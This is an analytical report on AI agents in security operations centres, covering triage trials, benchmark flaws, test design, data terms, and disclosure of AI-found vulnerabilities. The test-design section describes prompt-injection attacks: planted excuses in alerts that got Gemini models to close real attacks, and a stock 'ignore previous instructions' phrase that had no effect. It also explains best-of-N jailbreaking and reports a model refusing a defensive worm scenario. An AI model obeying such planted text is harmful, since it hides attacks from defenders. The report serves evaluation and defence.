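A controlled trial can show what AI changes for the people using it. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft agent that sorts emails which employees have reported as phishing, meaning attempts to trick them into giving away passwords or opening malware. Microsoft recruited 167 outside security analysts, assigned them at random to three groups and had each judge 25 emails:

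- 52 analysts worked without AI, on emails in random order.
- 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it considered malicious first.
- 59 got the emails in the agent's order but didn't know that an AI was involved.

Bono calculated that analysts who saw the agent's verdicts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without AI. The calculation assumes that analysts never open an email the agent has cleared, and about 83% of the gain came from skipping those emails, not from the agent's explanations. It also assumes that the agent is never wrong, because it made no mistakes on the study's 93 real emails. With an agent that catches 80% of malicious emails and is right about 80% of those it flags, and with more malicious emails in the queue, the figure was 3.1 times.

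Bono planted mistakes in the agent's verdicts to see how analysts would handle them. When the agent labelled a malicious email harmless and gave a plausible reason, analysts who saw the verdict missed 46% of these emails, while analysts without AI missed 17%. Labelling harmless emails malicious had much less effect, as both groups wrongly judged about half of those emails malicious.

Bono concludes that analysts needn't read emails the agent has cleared, since they usually agree with it. But the same figures suggest that if the agent wrongly cleared 20 of 100 malicious emails, analysts without AI would catch about 17 of those 20, and analysts who see the agent's verdicts would catch about 11. Under Bono's recommendation, nobody would catch any. Reading every cleared email would use up the time the agent saves, but a SOC could have someone check a random sample without seeing the verdicts.

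*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), based on interviews with 25 SOC practitioners, identifies over-reliance on language models as a central concern among them.

A much smaller trial, *ContextBuddy* (2025), gave people guidance on which features of an intrusion alert to examine. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 86.5%, and the average time per alert fell from 187 seconds to 142. A version that gave repeated guidance did not improve accuracy. The percentages imply only 13 participants judging four alerts each, so the trial is better evidence that the form of guidance matters than it is of the size of the benefit.

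### Inside working SOCs

In the longest study of analysts' questions, Singh and colleagues collected 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at one organisation sent to GPT-4 over ten months. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that 31% of the queries were about understanding, analysing or writing commands, and 22% were about drafting or editing text. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) reports that analysts mostly used the model to understand what they were looking at and made the decisions themselves. These counts don't show whether GPT-4's answers were correct.

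*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving et al., 2026) studied the use of an AI agent in live alert triage. Two doctoral students worked as analysts at a university security operations center for about 14 months. They built an agent that uses models running inside the university's own network to gather evidence and draft a report. For the last four months, they offered it to experienced colleagues, six of whom used it on 108 alerts.

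At first, analysts used the agent on only three alerts in more than four weeks, and one insisted on repeating its searches by hand. The students then made the agent attach screenshots of the pages its evidence came from, so analysts could check its work quickly. The analysis itself hadn't changed, but analysts used the agent on 105 alerts over the next two months.

Analysts reused at least some of the agent's text in 91% of their final reports but kept its verdict in only 67%. The agent's verdicts were often less certain than theirs. For example, it marked 15 alerts about one tunnelling service as uncertain, but the analysts closed them as harmless because students at the university often set up such tunnels.

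Banstola and colleagues estimate that the heaviest users saved 30–50% of their time, using the analysts' own estimates of how long the work takes by hand as the baseline. The study doesn't measure accuracy, because the analysts had seen the agent's reasoning and couldn't judge its answers independently. The agent labeled 38 of the 108 alerts harmless. If it and an analyst both missed a real attack among them, the study's records wouldn't show it. Analysts also chose which alerts to give the agent, so the results may not hold for the whole queue.

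### Faults that keep coming back

A model may do well on a test based on an old attack because its training data described that attack. ExCyTIn-Bench re-enacts real attacks, including a 2021 ransomware campaign, and a model could have learned the attackers' methods from published reports. Chona and colleagues shift the times and disguise the names in public recordings of attacks. This stops a model from recognising a username, but the model could still recognise the sequence of steps.

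Tuning a system on known attacks has a similar effect. Canale wrote ten new attack types after finishing the detection rules. The tuned rules caught 85% of the earlier types but only 22% of the new ones, and a system that also combined weak signals fell from 97% to 30%. Ordinary changes over time can also cause a system to miss threats. In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) tuned a triage system until it missed no high-risk alerts in the data it learned from. On later alerts, it missed none in three of four scenarios but caught only 80.7% of the high-risk alerts in the fourth.

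The labels used to score these systems can also be wrong. *CORTEX* (2025) notes that many triage systems learn from analysts' past decisions. If testers score the results against the same kind of decisions, they reward a system for repeating the analysts' mistakes and penalize it for finding attacks the analysts missed. For example, if staff at the federal agency had closed the Stowaway alert as harmless, a system that flagged it would have been marked wrong. Labels based on detection rules have the same problem, yet Chona and colleagues rely on them. Testers can avoid it by staging the attacks themselves.

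Speed and workload figures often leave out missed attacks. One design tested by Tsegai and colleagues sent only 8.5% of alerts to analysts, the lightest workload in their study, but it closed 54.2% of the attack alerts. Rapid7's claim that its analysts spend 25% less time on false positives also leaves out missed attacks.

Test scores can also leave out refusals. *SecRespond* (2026) tested how well models respond to break-ins. Claude Opus 4.7 refused one of the ten scenarios, which involved a worm, on every attempt. Its overall score of 79.0 on one of the two reported measures is an average of the other nine. A refusal gives a defender no help, and counting it as zero would lower the score to 71.1, well below the older Opus 4.6's 78.2.

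Sellers run many of the tests, including Microsoft's trial, Simbian's benchmark and *Carbon Filter*. Their results can still be useful, and Bono published the damaging 46% figure, but sellers choose what to emphasise. For example, Bono reports in the summary that analysts didn't simply accept the agent's verdicts that activity was malicious, but leaves out how often they accepted a false all-clear.

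### What a good joint test would contain

A developer and a defender could avoid most of these faults by testing together. Suppose the invented SOC belongs to a group of hospitals. The hospitals record a month of their normal logs, and an outside red team attacks a copy of their network. Testers then merge the attack records into the month's logs. This gives them real background traffic and a reliable list of the staged attacks, without putting patients at risk. An agent can't examine a live machine in a recording, so the testers should then run a few supervised attacks on the real network.

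The red team should use methods that appeared after the model's training data ends, or new variations of old ones, and it needs enough attacks to measure the miss rate. By the formula above, a system would have to catch 59 out of 59 attacks before testers could be reasonably confident that it misses fewer than 5%, and 299 out of 299 for fewer than 1%. If it missed three out of 60, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%. Preparing 60 attacks would take about a month of working time at three hours each, or about three and a half years at three weeks each.

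One group of analysts should work with AI and another without it, on the same alerts. Neither group could read all 300,000 alerts in the month, so each would get the attack alerts mixed with a few thousand harmless ones. Attacks would be much more common in this mix than on a normal day, so testers would then have to calculate how many false alarms a normal day would produce. The recorded logs might also contain real attacks, so independent reviewers should check a sample of the alerts that everyone closed, without seeing anyone's verdicts.

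Each attack should be tested with and without misleading text that an outsider could have planted. The red team should be able to see the AI's verdict and try again, because fixed phrases are too easy a test. In Canale's experiments, stock instructions such as "ignore previous instructions" never changed Gemini 4's verdict. Plausible excuses, such as a claim that engineers had approved a debugging tool for an urgent repair, worked better. An attacker who could retry got a smaller Gemini model to close 22% of the remaining attack cases on the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. Against Gemini 4, the attacker succeeded in 17% of cases on the first attempt, and three more attempts did not raise that figure.

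Before the test, both sides should agree to count refusals as misses, as well as any attack for which no alert reaches an analyst. They should also agree that the hospitals may publish the results whatever they are. The developer could have a few weeks to correct factual errors and ask the hospitals to withhold details that would help an attacker, but it should have no veto.

The developer would need to provide:

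- the exact model that customers will use, unchanged for the whole test;
- the date its training data ends, and a search of that data for the attacks the red team plans to use;
- permission for the red team to build attacks and plant misleading text, with a model that won't refuse to help;
- a full record of the AI's searches and their results, so that testers can see why it missed an attack;
- engineers to set the system up, who then leave it alone until the test is over;
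- credits for using the model, which would come to about $33,000 for the month at AIDA's cost of 11 cents per alert.

Analysts' time would probably be the hospitals' largest expense. If each of 3,000 alerts took 20 minutes, the group without AI would need 1,000 hours. Few hospitals could spare that much time, so a developer that wants a fair comparison should pay for it, perhaps through a body that runs one test for many hospitals.

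A new model would need a new test, but the recorded logs and the results from the group without AI could be reused. The attacks would not stay new for long once the hospitals had published them, so the red team should keep some of them secret, including from the developer, to test the next version.

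## How are data, money and responsibility divided in a collaboration?

A hospital group that ran this kind of joint test would have to hand over a month of logs, and might need the developer to pay for its analysts' time. Any defender working with a developer faces similar questions about what data to share and who pays for the work, though small defenders mostly have to accept terms the developer has already written.

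### Who keeps the records

An alert about an unfamiliar login can reveal an employee's name, location and working hours. The logs around it may contain private emails, passwords people typed into the wrong field, and enough detail to map the network. A model can't triage the alert without seeing some of this data, so many companies in regulated industries want zero data retention, under which the developer discards prompts and outputs after processing them.

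Developers want to keep prompts because some misuse is visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. A filter that examines each request separately can miss the pattern. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its Mythos-class models, which include Fable, for 30 days, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) that Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors didn't follow.

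By default, nobody at Anthropic can read these records. If an automatic system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they can't alter shows each time they do. Anthropic deletes the records after 30 days unless they have been flagged or the law requires keeping them. Defenders probably trigger more flags than most customers because their prompts are full of malware and attackers' commands, so more of their records may be kept longer.

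A defender can avoid the 30-day retention rule by using a less capable model. Anthropic's ordinary Opus and Sonnet models can triage alerts, and the rule doesn't apply to them outside the Cyber Verification Program. Inside the program, Anthropic requires retention for every member except organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos. Those organisations can use all of the program's models without retention for their own internal work.

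In September 2026 Anthropic announced another option, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it designed with more than 100 customers. The customer can store the records in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software scans recent activity for signs of misuse or stolen passwords and sends any flags to the customer, so no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storage and data transfer, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The company planned to make it broadly available in the autumn, and its October rules for the Cyber Verification Program still described it as forthcoming.

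This option suits a bank better than a small utility. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer has to provide staff to review the new queue of flags. A team that wanted AI because it had too many alerts would have even more to read. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that customers without an enterprise contract remain under the June rule.

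OpenAI still offers zero data retention to eligible customers of its API. In August it previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across requests. The records stay on the customer's infrastructure or in OpenAI's storage encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of a suspected problem, which they use to decide whether to act. The customer sees the full alert and can share records to appeal, as OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains.

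Anthropic's design should work well against a thief who has stolen an employee's login, but a customer who is the attacker would receive the flags about its own activity. OpenAI would get a warning in that case, but an authorised red-team exercise could trigger the same warning as a real break-in. The defender would then have to share its records or risk losing access.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI trains on business customers' data by default. Anthropic's commercial terms rule out training on content from paid services, and OpenAI trains on enterprise data only if the customer opts in. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a customer can turn on a setting that lets Anthropic use the data the customer submits, including for training. A SOC might have good reason to contribute, because developers need whole investigations with confirmed verdicts to train better triage models. But the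 setting isn't limited to chosen cases, so a SOC would be safer making a separate agreement and sending selected investigations with the names removed.

The two sides must also agree on who may share the findings. The first Glasswing agreements included confidentiality terms, which partners had requested partly because they feared attackers would target them. In May 2026, Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally share findings, tools and code with other companies, regulators, maintainers and the press, subject to responsible disclosure, according to *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026). Information also goes to the developer. Dragos, which protects industrial equipment, agreed to contribute its findings to Anthropic's reporting on the programme.

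### What the money pays for

Developers give defenders most of their help as credits, which pay for using the developer's own models.

| Programme | Amount | Form | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Project Glasswing, April 2026 | $100 million | Credits | Participants in the programme |
| Donations alongside Glasswing | $4 million | Cash | Open-source security organisations |
| Anthropic's programme for state and local governments, June 2026 | Up to $15 million | Credits | US state, local, tribal and territorial governments |
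| Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund, August 2026 | $35 million | Credits | Organisations helping open-source maintainers |
| OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program, April 2026 | $10 million | Credits | Teams with a record of finding and fixing vulnerabilities |
| OpenAI's Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, September 2026 | $1 billion | Subsidised access, training and support | Utilities, local governments, community banks, non-profits and maintainers |

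Anthropic's three credit schemes total $150 million, compared with $4 million in cash. A credit probably costs the developer less than its face value, because the price of using a model normally includes a profit. Credits may also make defenders more dependent on one supplier. The Next Web describes OpenAI's $1 billion in support as "credits, access and training rather than cash". OpenAI wants defenders to use it within six months, but a public utility that needs board approval for a new contract could miss much of that period.

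The grants also differ in purpose. The first recipients of OpenAI's $10 million included the security firms Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). Anthropic is starting the Defender Advantage Fund with a few large grants for patching live vulnerabilities, automating that work in ways other projects can copy, and making software resistant to whole classes of attack. A small defender that wants help with alerts would do better with the schemes for local governments and utilities.

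Credits don't pay for staff. Suppose a small water utility gets 200 security alerts a day. At AIDA's cost of 11 cents per alert, AI triage would cost $22 a day, or about $8,000 a year. If the system sends ten of those alerts a day to an employee who costs $60 an hour and spends 20 minutes on each, the checking costs $200 a day, or $73,000 a year. StateScoop reports that smaller governments can apply to Anthropic for up to $100,000 in credits. That would cover about 12 years of AI triage if the credits didn't expire, but none of the checking. The utility would also have to pay someone to connect its logs, test patches and replace equipment that no longer gets them.

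OpenAI charges all verified US government bodies half price for Daybreak Blue and the standard rate for Daybreak Red.

Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, launched on 8 October 2026, provides engineers, AI models and research on attackers to companies that already protect industrial equipment. Those companies use the help to find and fix flaws in their customers' systems. The 11 founding partners include CrowdStrike, Dragos, Hitachi and Rockwell Automation. Anthropic is starting with a small group of providers to learn which strategies work, according to *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026).

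Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*, noted that Anthropic had not said at the launch whether partners would get the models free or who would pay for the computing. Sabin also found it unclear how partners would test and install fixes without disrupting a utility. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*, reports that operators often can't take industrial systems offline to patch them, so known flaws can remain for years. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI use in US critical infrastructure is growing faster than the ability to guard against its risks. Before letting anyone install a fix, a utility should therefore ask its supplier how it will test the fix and who pays if the fix stops a pump.

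Some of the most useful help may come from organisations that utilities already know. OpenAI's pilot with MS-ISAC, a centre that shares threat information among US state and local bodies, combines Daybreak access with training and hands-on assistance. The American Public Power Association has its own programme to help local utilities assess and improve their security, according to S&P Global.

### Who answers for mistakes

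Under Anthropic's rules, the people using the model are responsible for approving both a red team's tests and Claude Security's patches. Defenders must decide for themselves whether an AI may close an alert or disconnect a machine.

Human approval is a weak safeguard if the person has no time to think, and analysts in Bono's trial often accepted a plausible but wrong all-clear. An employee who approves 200 verdicts a day may get the blame for missing an attack they had no realistic chance to catch. For triage, carefully checking a random sample of verdicts is a better use of that employee's time.

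Approval is more useful before a shutdown, because shutdowns are rarer and a mistake does immediate harm. An agent that wrongly disconnects an office laptop interrupts someone's work for an hour, but one that disconnects a pump's control computer could leave a town without water. The agent might therefore isolate laptops on its own, while a plant operator approves anything that affects the pumps.

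If something goes wrong anyway, the defender is likely to bear most of the loss. Anthropic's June 2026 *Service Specific Terms* describe beta services as unsuitable for production use, provide them "as-is", and limit Anthropic's liability to $1,000 or the fees the customer paid in the past 12 months, whichever is less. The limit might be zero for a customer that had used only free credits. Even $1,000 would cover only 0.5% of the $200,000 loss from a missed attack in the invented SOC. The terms matter because new security tools often start in beta, as Claude Security did. For other services, the limit depends on the main contract, which a large customer may be able to negotiate.

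A developer can reasonably refuse unlimited liability for the networks that use its model. It doesn't choose what the utility logs or which alerts the AI may close, and such liability could make it withdraw free services altogether. These reasons are weaker for faults that only the developer can prevent, such as leaking retained logs or replacing the model with a worse one without notice. A fair contract would set a much higher liability limit for those faults.

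### Working through a supplier

Many small defenders will get AI through a security company, which changes the terms of their access. The security company needs Anthropic's approval for each service or product it offers clients, and must name a company officer who signs off on it. Anthropic accepts services run by the security company's own staff and defensive products in which customers can't direct the model, but not yet products that let customers write prompts.

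Data retention has to stay on in those defensive products, so a utility that buys one can't get zero retention, even if it could have got an exemption as a direct customer of Anthropic. Suppliers that build alert triage on Anthropic's ordinary public models don't need this approval, so a utility should ask which arrangement its supplier uses. It should also ask the supplier to accept responsibility for errors, since the utility may have no contract with Anthropic.

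Access can end suddenly, because Anthropic decides "in our sole discretion" whether to withdraw it after a breach of its policies, and the program's rules don't guarantee a notice period. An organisation that exceeds the user limit for Red Team Access, even by mistake, also loses the program's permissions in all of its API workspaces until it removes the extra users.

Governments can also cut off access. According to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic received the order imposing the June export controls at 5:21 p.m. and had to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 abruptly. Anthropic's other models kept working, so a utility that had tested an alternative could have switched that evening.

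### Sample terms for a small utility

If the water utility with 200 alerts a day wants a supplier to provide AI triage, it could propose the terms below. They include a test of 59 attacks because, by the earlier calculation, a system that catches all 59 probably misses fewer than 5% of attacks.

| | Terms to propose | What current programmes offer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The supplier removes names where it can. Nobody keeps prompts for more than 30 days or trains on them without written consent. The utility learns within a day if a person outside it reads its records. | Anthropic keeps Mythos-class records for 30 days, with exceptions. Both companies offer zero retention to some customers, and neither trains on business data by default. Eligible Anthropic customers can get logs of who opened their records. |
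| Trial period | The AI spends one month on alerts that staff have already resolved and two months on live alerts, without closing any. Credits cover all three months. | Both companies offer credits or subsidised access to some utilities, but no standard trial. |
| Error limits | The AI must catch 59 out of 59 recorded attacks and pass on no more than ten alerts on a normal day. Staff read five closed alerts a day at random. If they find a real attack, automatic closing stops until the supplier has fixed the cause. | Neither company advertises a guaranteed error rate. |
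| Human approval | The AI closes only the types of alert on a written list. A plant operator approves any action that could affect the water supply. | Anthropic requires approval for patches in Claude Security. The utility has to set its own rules for triage. |
| Right to publish | The utility may publish error rates and warn other utilities about attacks. The supplier gets two weeks to correct factual errors in a report on error rates, but can't delay a warning. | Anthropic lets Glasswing partners share findings, subject to responsible disclosure. |
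| Exit | The supplier gives 90 days' notice unless the law or an emergency prevents it. It keeps a second model ready, hands over all verdicts and notes, and deletes its copies within 30 days. | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program promises no notice. Anthropic deletes most retained records after 30 days. |

A small utility negotiating alone is unlikely to get the error limits or the notice period. Large customers have had more success. Anthropic, for example, developed its customer-held storage with a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Utilities could negotiate together through MS-ISAC or the American Public Power Association, and share one set of recorded attacks instead of each staging 59 of its own.

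## Do the flaws that developers' models find get fixed?

Companies that use a developer's model to search their own code have fixed many of the flaws it found, but open-source projects have fixed a much smaller share. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 suspected vulnerabilities to open-source maintainers, who had patched 629 of them, or about 12%. Anthropic also had more than 30,000 possible flaws that it had not yet reported.

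### From candidate to installed patch

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any crash or guess at a vulnerability that Claude produces. Anthropic passes candidates to six outside security firms. A firm reproduces the problem, judges how serious it is, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report for the maintainer. Anthropic (2026) calls this human review "the rate limiting step".

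The maintainer then repeats the vulnerability triage with knowledge that the firm may lack. For example, the firm can show that a very long file name crashes a program, but the maintainer knows whether a stranger could supply that file name. If the flaw is real and worth fixing, the maintainer writes a patch, tests it and releases a new version.

Many users remain exposed even after a project releases a fix. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, and built an exploit that forged certificates, the digital documents that prove a website's identity. An attacker could have used the exploit to run a fake bank site that looked genuine to customers. wolfSSL had a patch by May 2026, according to Anthropic, but a device with the old library stays vulnerable until its manufacturer prepares an update and the owner installs it. Anthropic counts a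 flaw as patched when the project releases the fix, so its figures don't show how many devices have been updated.

Anthropic tracks the earlier steps in a public ledger. Each entry starts as a cryptographic hash of one finding. Anthropic adds the severity ratings after it tells the maintainer about the flaw, and the project's name when the period for fixing it privately ends.

### How long flaws stay secret

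Google made 90 days the usual limit. Its vulnerability research team, Project Zero, publishes a flaw after 90 days whether or not the vendor has fixed it. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* describes a dispute with Microsoft that this caused in 2015. Google then added a grace period for vendors whose patch is nearly ready. In 2025 it began a trial of naming the affected product within a week of reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw. The trial includes Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding vulnerabilities.

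OpenAI is more flexible about timing. The policy it introduced in June 2025 set no default deadline for public disclosure. This helps a volunteer who needs time for a difficult repair, but users have no date by which they will learn of the danger. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* requires a security engineer to review every flaw that an automated system finds before OpenAI reports it.

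Anthropic started with Google's 90-day disclosure deadline and is now cutting it to 30 days for serious bugs. The new limits apply to reports it sends from 1 January 2027, according to Zorz (2026, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*).

| | Anthropic, reports sent in 2026 | Anthropic, reports sent from 2027 | Google's Project Zero, 2025 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
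| Time to fix before publication | 90 days | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest | 90 days |
| If attackers already use the flaw | 7 days | 7 days | 7 days |
| Wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Extra time | For unusually complex or widespread repairs | Agreed with the vendor for infrastructure, other software that is hard to update, and internet standards | Up to 14 days if a patch is nearly ready |

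If a maintainer doesn't answer, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. Maintainers still decide whether to fix a flaw and whether to publish an advisory. Anthropic decides when to publish and whether to allow more time.

Anthropic has not always kept to its own deadlines for publishing flaws. In June, VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, pointed out that 168 findings would reach the 90-day limit within a month, and called this the real test of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic has since published details of many flaws. But in November it was still withholding details of some serious ones that were past the deadline, and it gave their maintainers 30 more days. The extension was probably kind to the maintainers, but people running the software had been relying on the original deadline.

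The case for shorter deadlines is that flaws no longer stay secret for long. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the old limits assumed people would write the fixes and that nobody else was likely to find the same bug. Models now help people write fixes and find the same bugs. If a criminal using a model will find a flaw next month, keeping it private for two more months while it is fixed mostly helps the criminal.

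The case against is that publishing an unpatched flaw tells every criminal about it at once. Suppose that maintainers receive reports of 100 serious flaws. With a 90-day deadline, they take 40 days on average to fix a flaw, and ten flaws are still unpatched at publication. With a 30-day deadline, they take 20 days on average, but 25 are still unpatched. The shorter deadline removes 100 × 20 = 2,000 days, or about 67 months, in which attackers could have found a secret flaw for themselves. It also publishes 15 more flaws that have no patch. If attackers find a share *r* of secret flaws each month, the shorter deadline exposes fewer flaws only when

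67 × *r* > 15,

which means that *r* has to be more than about 22% a month. The threshold would be lower if many users could protect themselves after publication, for example by switching off the affected feature.

Nobody has published a good estimate of *r*. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that projects had patched 18 of the flaws in the ledger before Anthropic reported them. So other people do find or accidentally fix some of the same flaws, but 18 cases alone are far from enough to justify 30 days.

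If others often rediscover the same flaws, Anthropic also has a reason to report them sooner. Its policy's deadline for maintainers starts when Anthropic sends its report, but a candidate flaw can wait in Anthropic's queue for months before then. A developer that expects a volunteer to fix a serious flaw in 30 days should set itself a similar limit for reporting flaws it has confirmed.

### Two very different counts

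Companies in Anthropic's Project Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to Claims Journal. The figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate may be too high, since partners who found many vulnerabilities had more reason to answer the survey. Outsiders can't check the survey total because companies often patch their own software without announcing each flaw.

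The survey total also counts flaws found, and there is no matching count of flaws fixed. Mosk's comparison of firms with and without early access suggests that those with access are keeping up with fixes, since they disclosed many more flaws and fixed them as quickly as before. But the comparison covered only large firms and flaws that became public.

Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software is much easier to track. By 2 November, its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Anthropic had reported 1,862 findings after this review and another 3,225 without an independent check. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the reports.

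The firms had confirmed 4,147 more findings than Anthropic had reported through them. Some of those are duplicates or flaws that somebody had already reported, and others may have reached maintainers directly. But Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed flaws are still waiting to be reported because it lacks the capacity to report them. These flaws are the clearest case for a duty to warn, because Anthropic has information that maintainers need and hasn't passed it on.

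The best-known criticism of the programme uses the ledger instead. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the 37,966 candidates with the 217 that the ledger marked as fixed, which is 0.57%. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) breaks down the ledger's 7,349 entries. Removing 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries leaves 5,276 that were counted as valid and unique. Of these, Anthropic had yet to report 193, had reported 4,866 that had no recorded fix, and had reported 217 that were fixed. The count of valid entries may be too high, since many of these reports never had an outside review.

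The backlog has grown since September:

| | Early September | 2 November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 26,153 | 37,966 | +11,813 |
| Entries in the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 | +4,613 |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | 202 | 217 | +15 |
| Patched, on Anthropic's dashboard | 421 | 629 | +208 |

VulnCheck emphasises the 15 new fixes, but that figure looks badly out of date compared with the last row. On its dashboard, Anthropic counts every reported flaw that it knows the project has released a fix for, even if the maintainer never replied. By that count, maintainers fixed 208 more flaws in two months, about 14 times as many as the ledger shows. The ledger probably lags because Anthropic updates it in occasional batches and holds back details for weeks after a patch. Anthropic also misses some fixes because projects don't always announce them.

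Under Anthropic's definitions, a "duplicate" is a bug that Anthropic had listed twice. VulnCheck also misreads the rise in duplicates, from two to more than 1,600, as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic withholds them. Listing a bug twice is a different fault, and it burdens maintainers. Poireault reports that by October Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports directly to maintainers who had asked for them. In November Anthropic counted only 3,225, mainly because it had discovered that many were repeats. Roughly a third of the reports may therefore have wasted a maintainer's time.

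VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the subject. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that VulnCheck's article ends with an advertisement for its own products. He checked the article's numbers against Anthropic's and found them accurate but selectively interpreted. He points out that the 94.2% applies only to the 17% of candidates that firms have reviewed. Since Anthropic sends the candidates that look most serious for review first, the rest could turn out better or worse.

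Even on the more favourable figures, most reported flaws remain open. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that "almost none of them has been patched" and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Anthropic could reasonably answer then that most maintainers were still within their 90 days. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws (6%), according to dashboard figures that Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, passed on to an open-source security mailing list. The share had doubled by November, but Anthropic had expected "many more patches to land soon", and it can no longer explain the low share by saying that the effort has only just begun.

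### Firefox and curl

Mozilla had the best result of any named project. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Because Mozilla was searching its own code, its engineers could choose what to look for, ask the model follow-up questions and put the fixes into the next release without contacting anyone else. Companies that used Anthropic's Claude Security tool on their own code had a similar advantage, and they patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the tool's first three weeks. The tool used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, so maintainers' time probably limits repairs more than the model's skill does.

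curl, the download tool that Daniel Stenberg maintains, had a much less useful experience. In May, Anthropic's model reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in it. After hours of checking, three turned out to be false positives and one was an ordinary bug with no effect on security. The fifth was a real vulnerability of low severity.

A larger batch followed in the autumn, and by 6 November Stenberg had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that were public, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were low-severity vulnerabilities and nine were awaiting a decision. Of the 25 public reports it had judged, curl had accepted six, or 24%, far below 94.2%.

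Part of the difference comes from what each side counts. Anthropic's rate includes real bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainer doesn't intend to fix, for example because no attacker could reach the faulty code. A security firm can honestly count these bugs as real, but the maintainer still spends time on reports that need no patch. curl is also an unusually hard target, because people have searched it for decades and the serious flaws that were easy to find are mostly gone. Other maintainers are happier with the reports they get. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, found Anthropic's reports "as good and sometimes better than what we get from people". He particularly values reports that include a working exploit, because an engineer can confirm the flaw straight away.

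Severity ratings also cause friction. In September, Garrity looked at ledger entries that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers had given those ratings to 51.3%. Claude's share was much lower among all its candidates. In May, it rated 6,202 of 23,019, or 27%, high or critical. Anthropic reports the most serious-looking candidates first, so maintainers mainly see the high ratings, including those that are too high.

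The outside firms assessed 1,752 candidates that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, and agreed with the rating for only 62.4%. A maintainer who sorts reports by Claude's ratings will therefore start with many of the wrong ones. From January, a rating that is too high could also shorten the maintainer's deadline by 15 days, because serious flaws get less time. Anthropic should set the deadline by the maintainer's own rating if they give a plausible reason for it.

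Since 26 October, Stenberg's curl project has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public posts, because of what it calls an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. Anyone can now help check these reports, and duplicates are easier to spot. Attackers can read them too, which is tolerable for minor flaws but would not be for serious ones.

### Ways to shorten the queue

Anthropic's main response to its review backlog is to let maintainers receive reports straight from the model, without review, by joining OSS Scanner, the free scanning service it launched in October. Before the launch, penetration testers checked 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version and judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for a report, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was wrong (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*). These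 results are good, though the testers weren't the maintainers and the sample left out less serious findings, which make up most of the candidates.

Maintainers can tell the scanner which inputs an attacker might control, how to rate severity and what kind of patch they want. Those instructions might have prevented some of curl's false alarms. Unreviewed findings have no mandatory deadline, but if Anthropic later confirms a finding through its ordinary process, the countdown can begin when Anthropic tells the maintainer.

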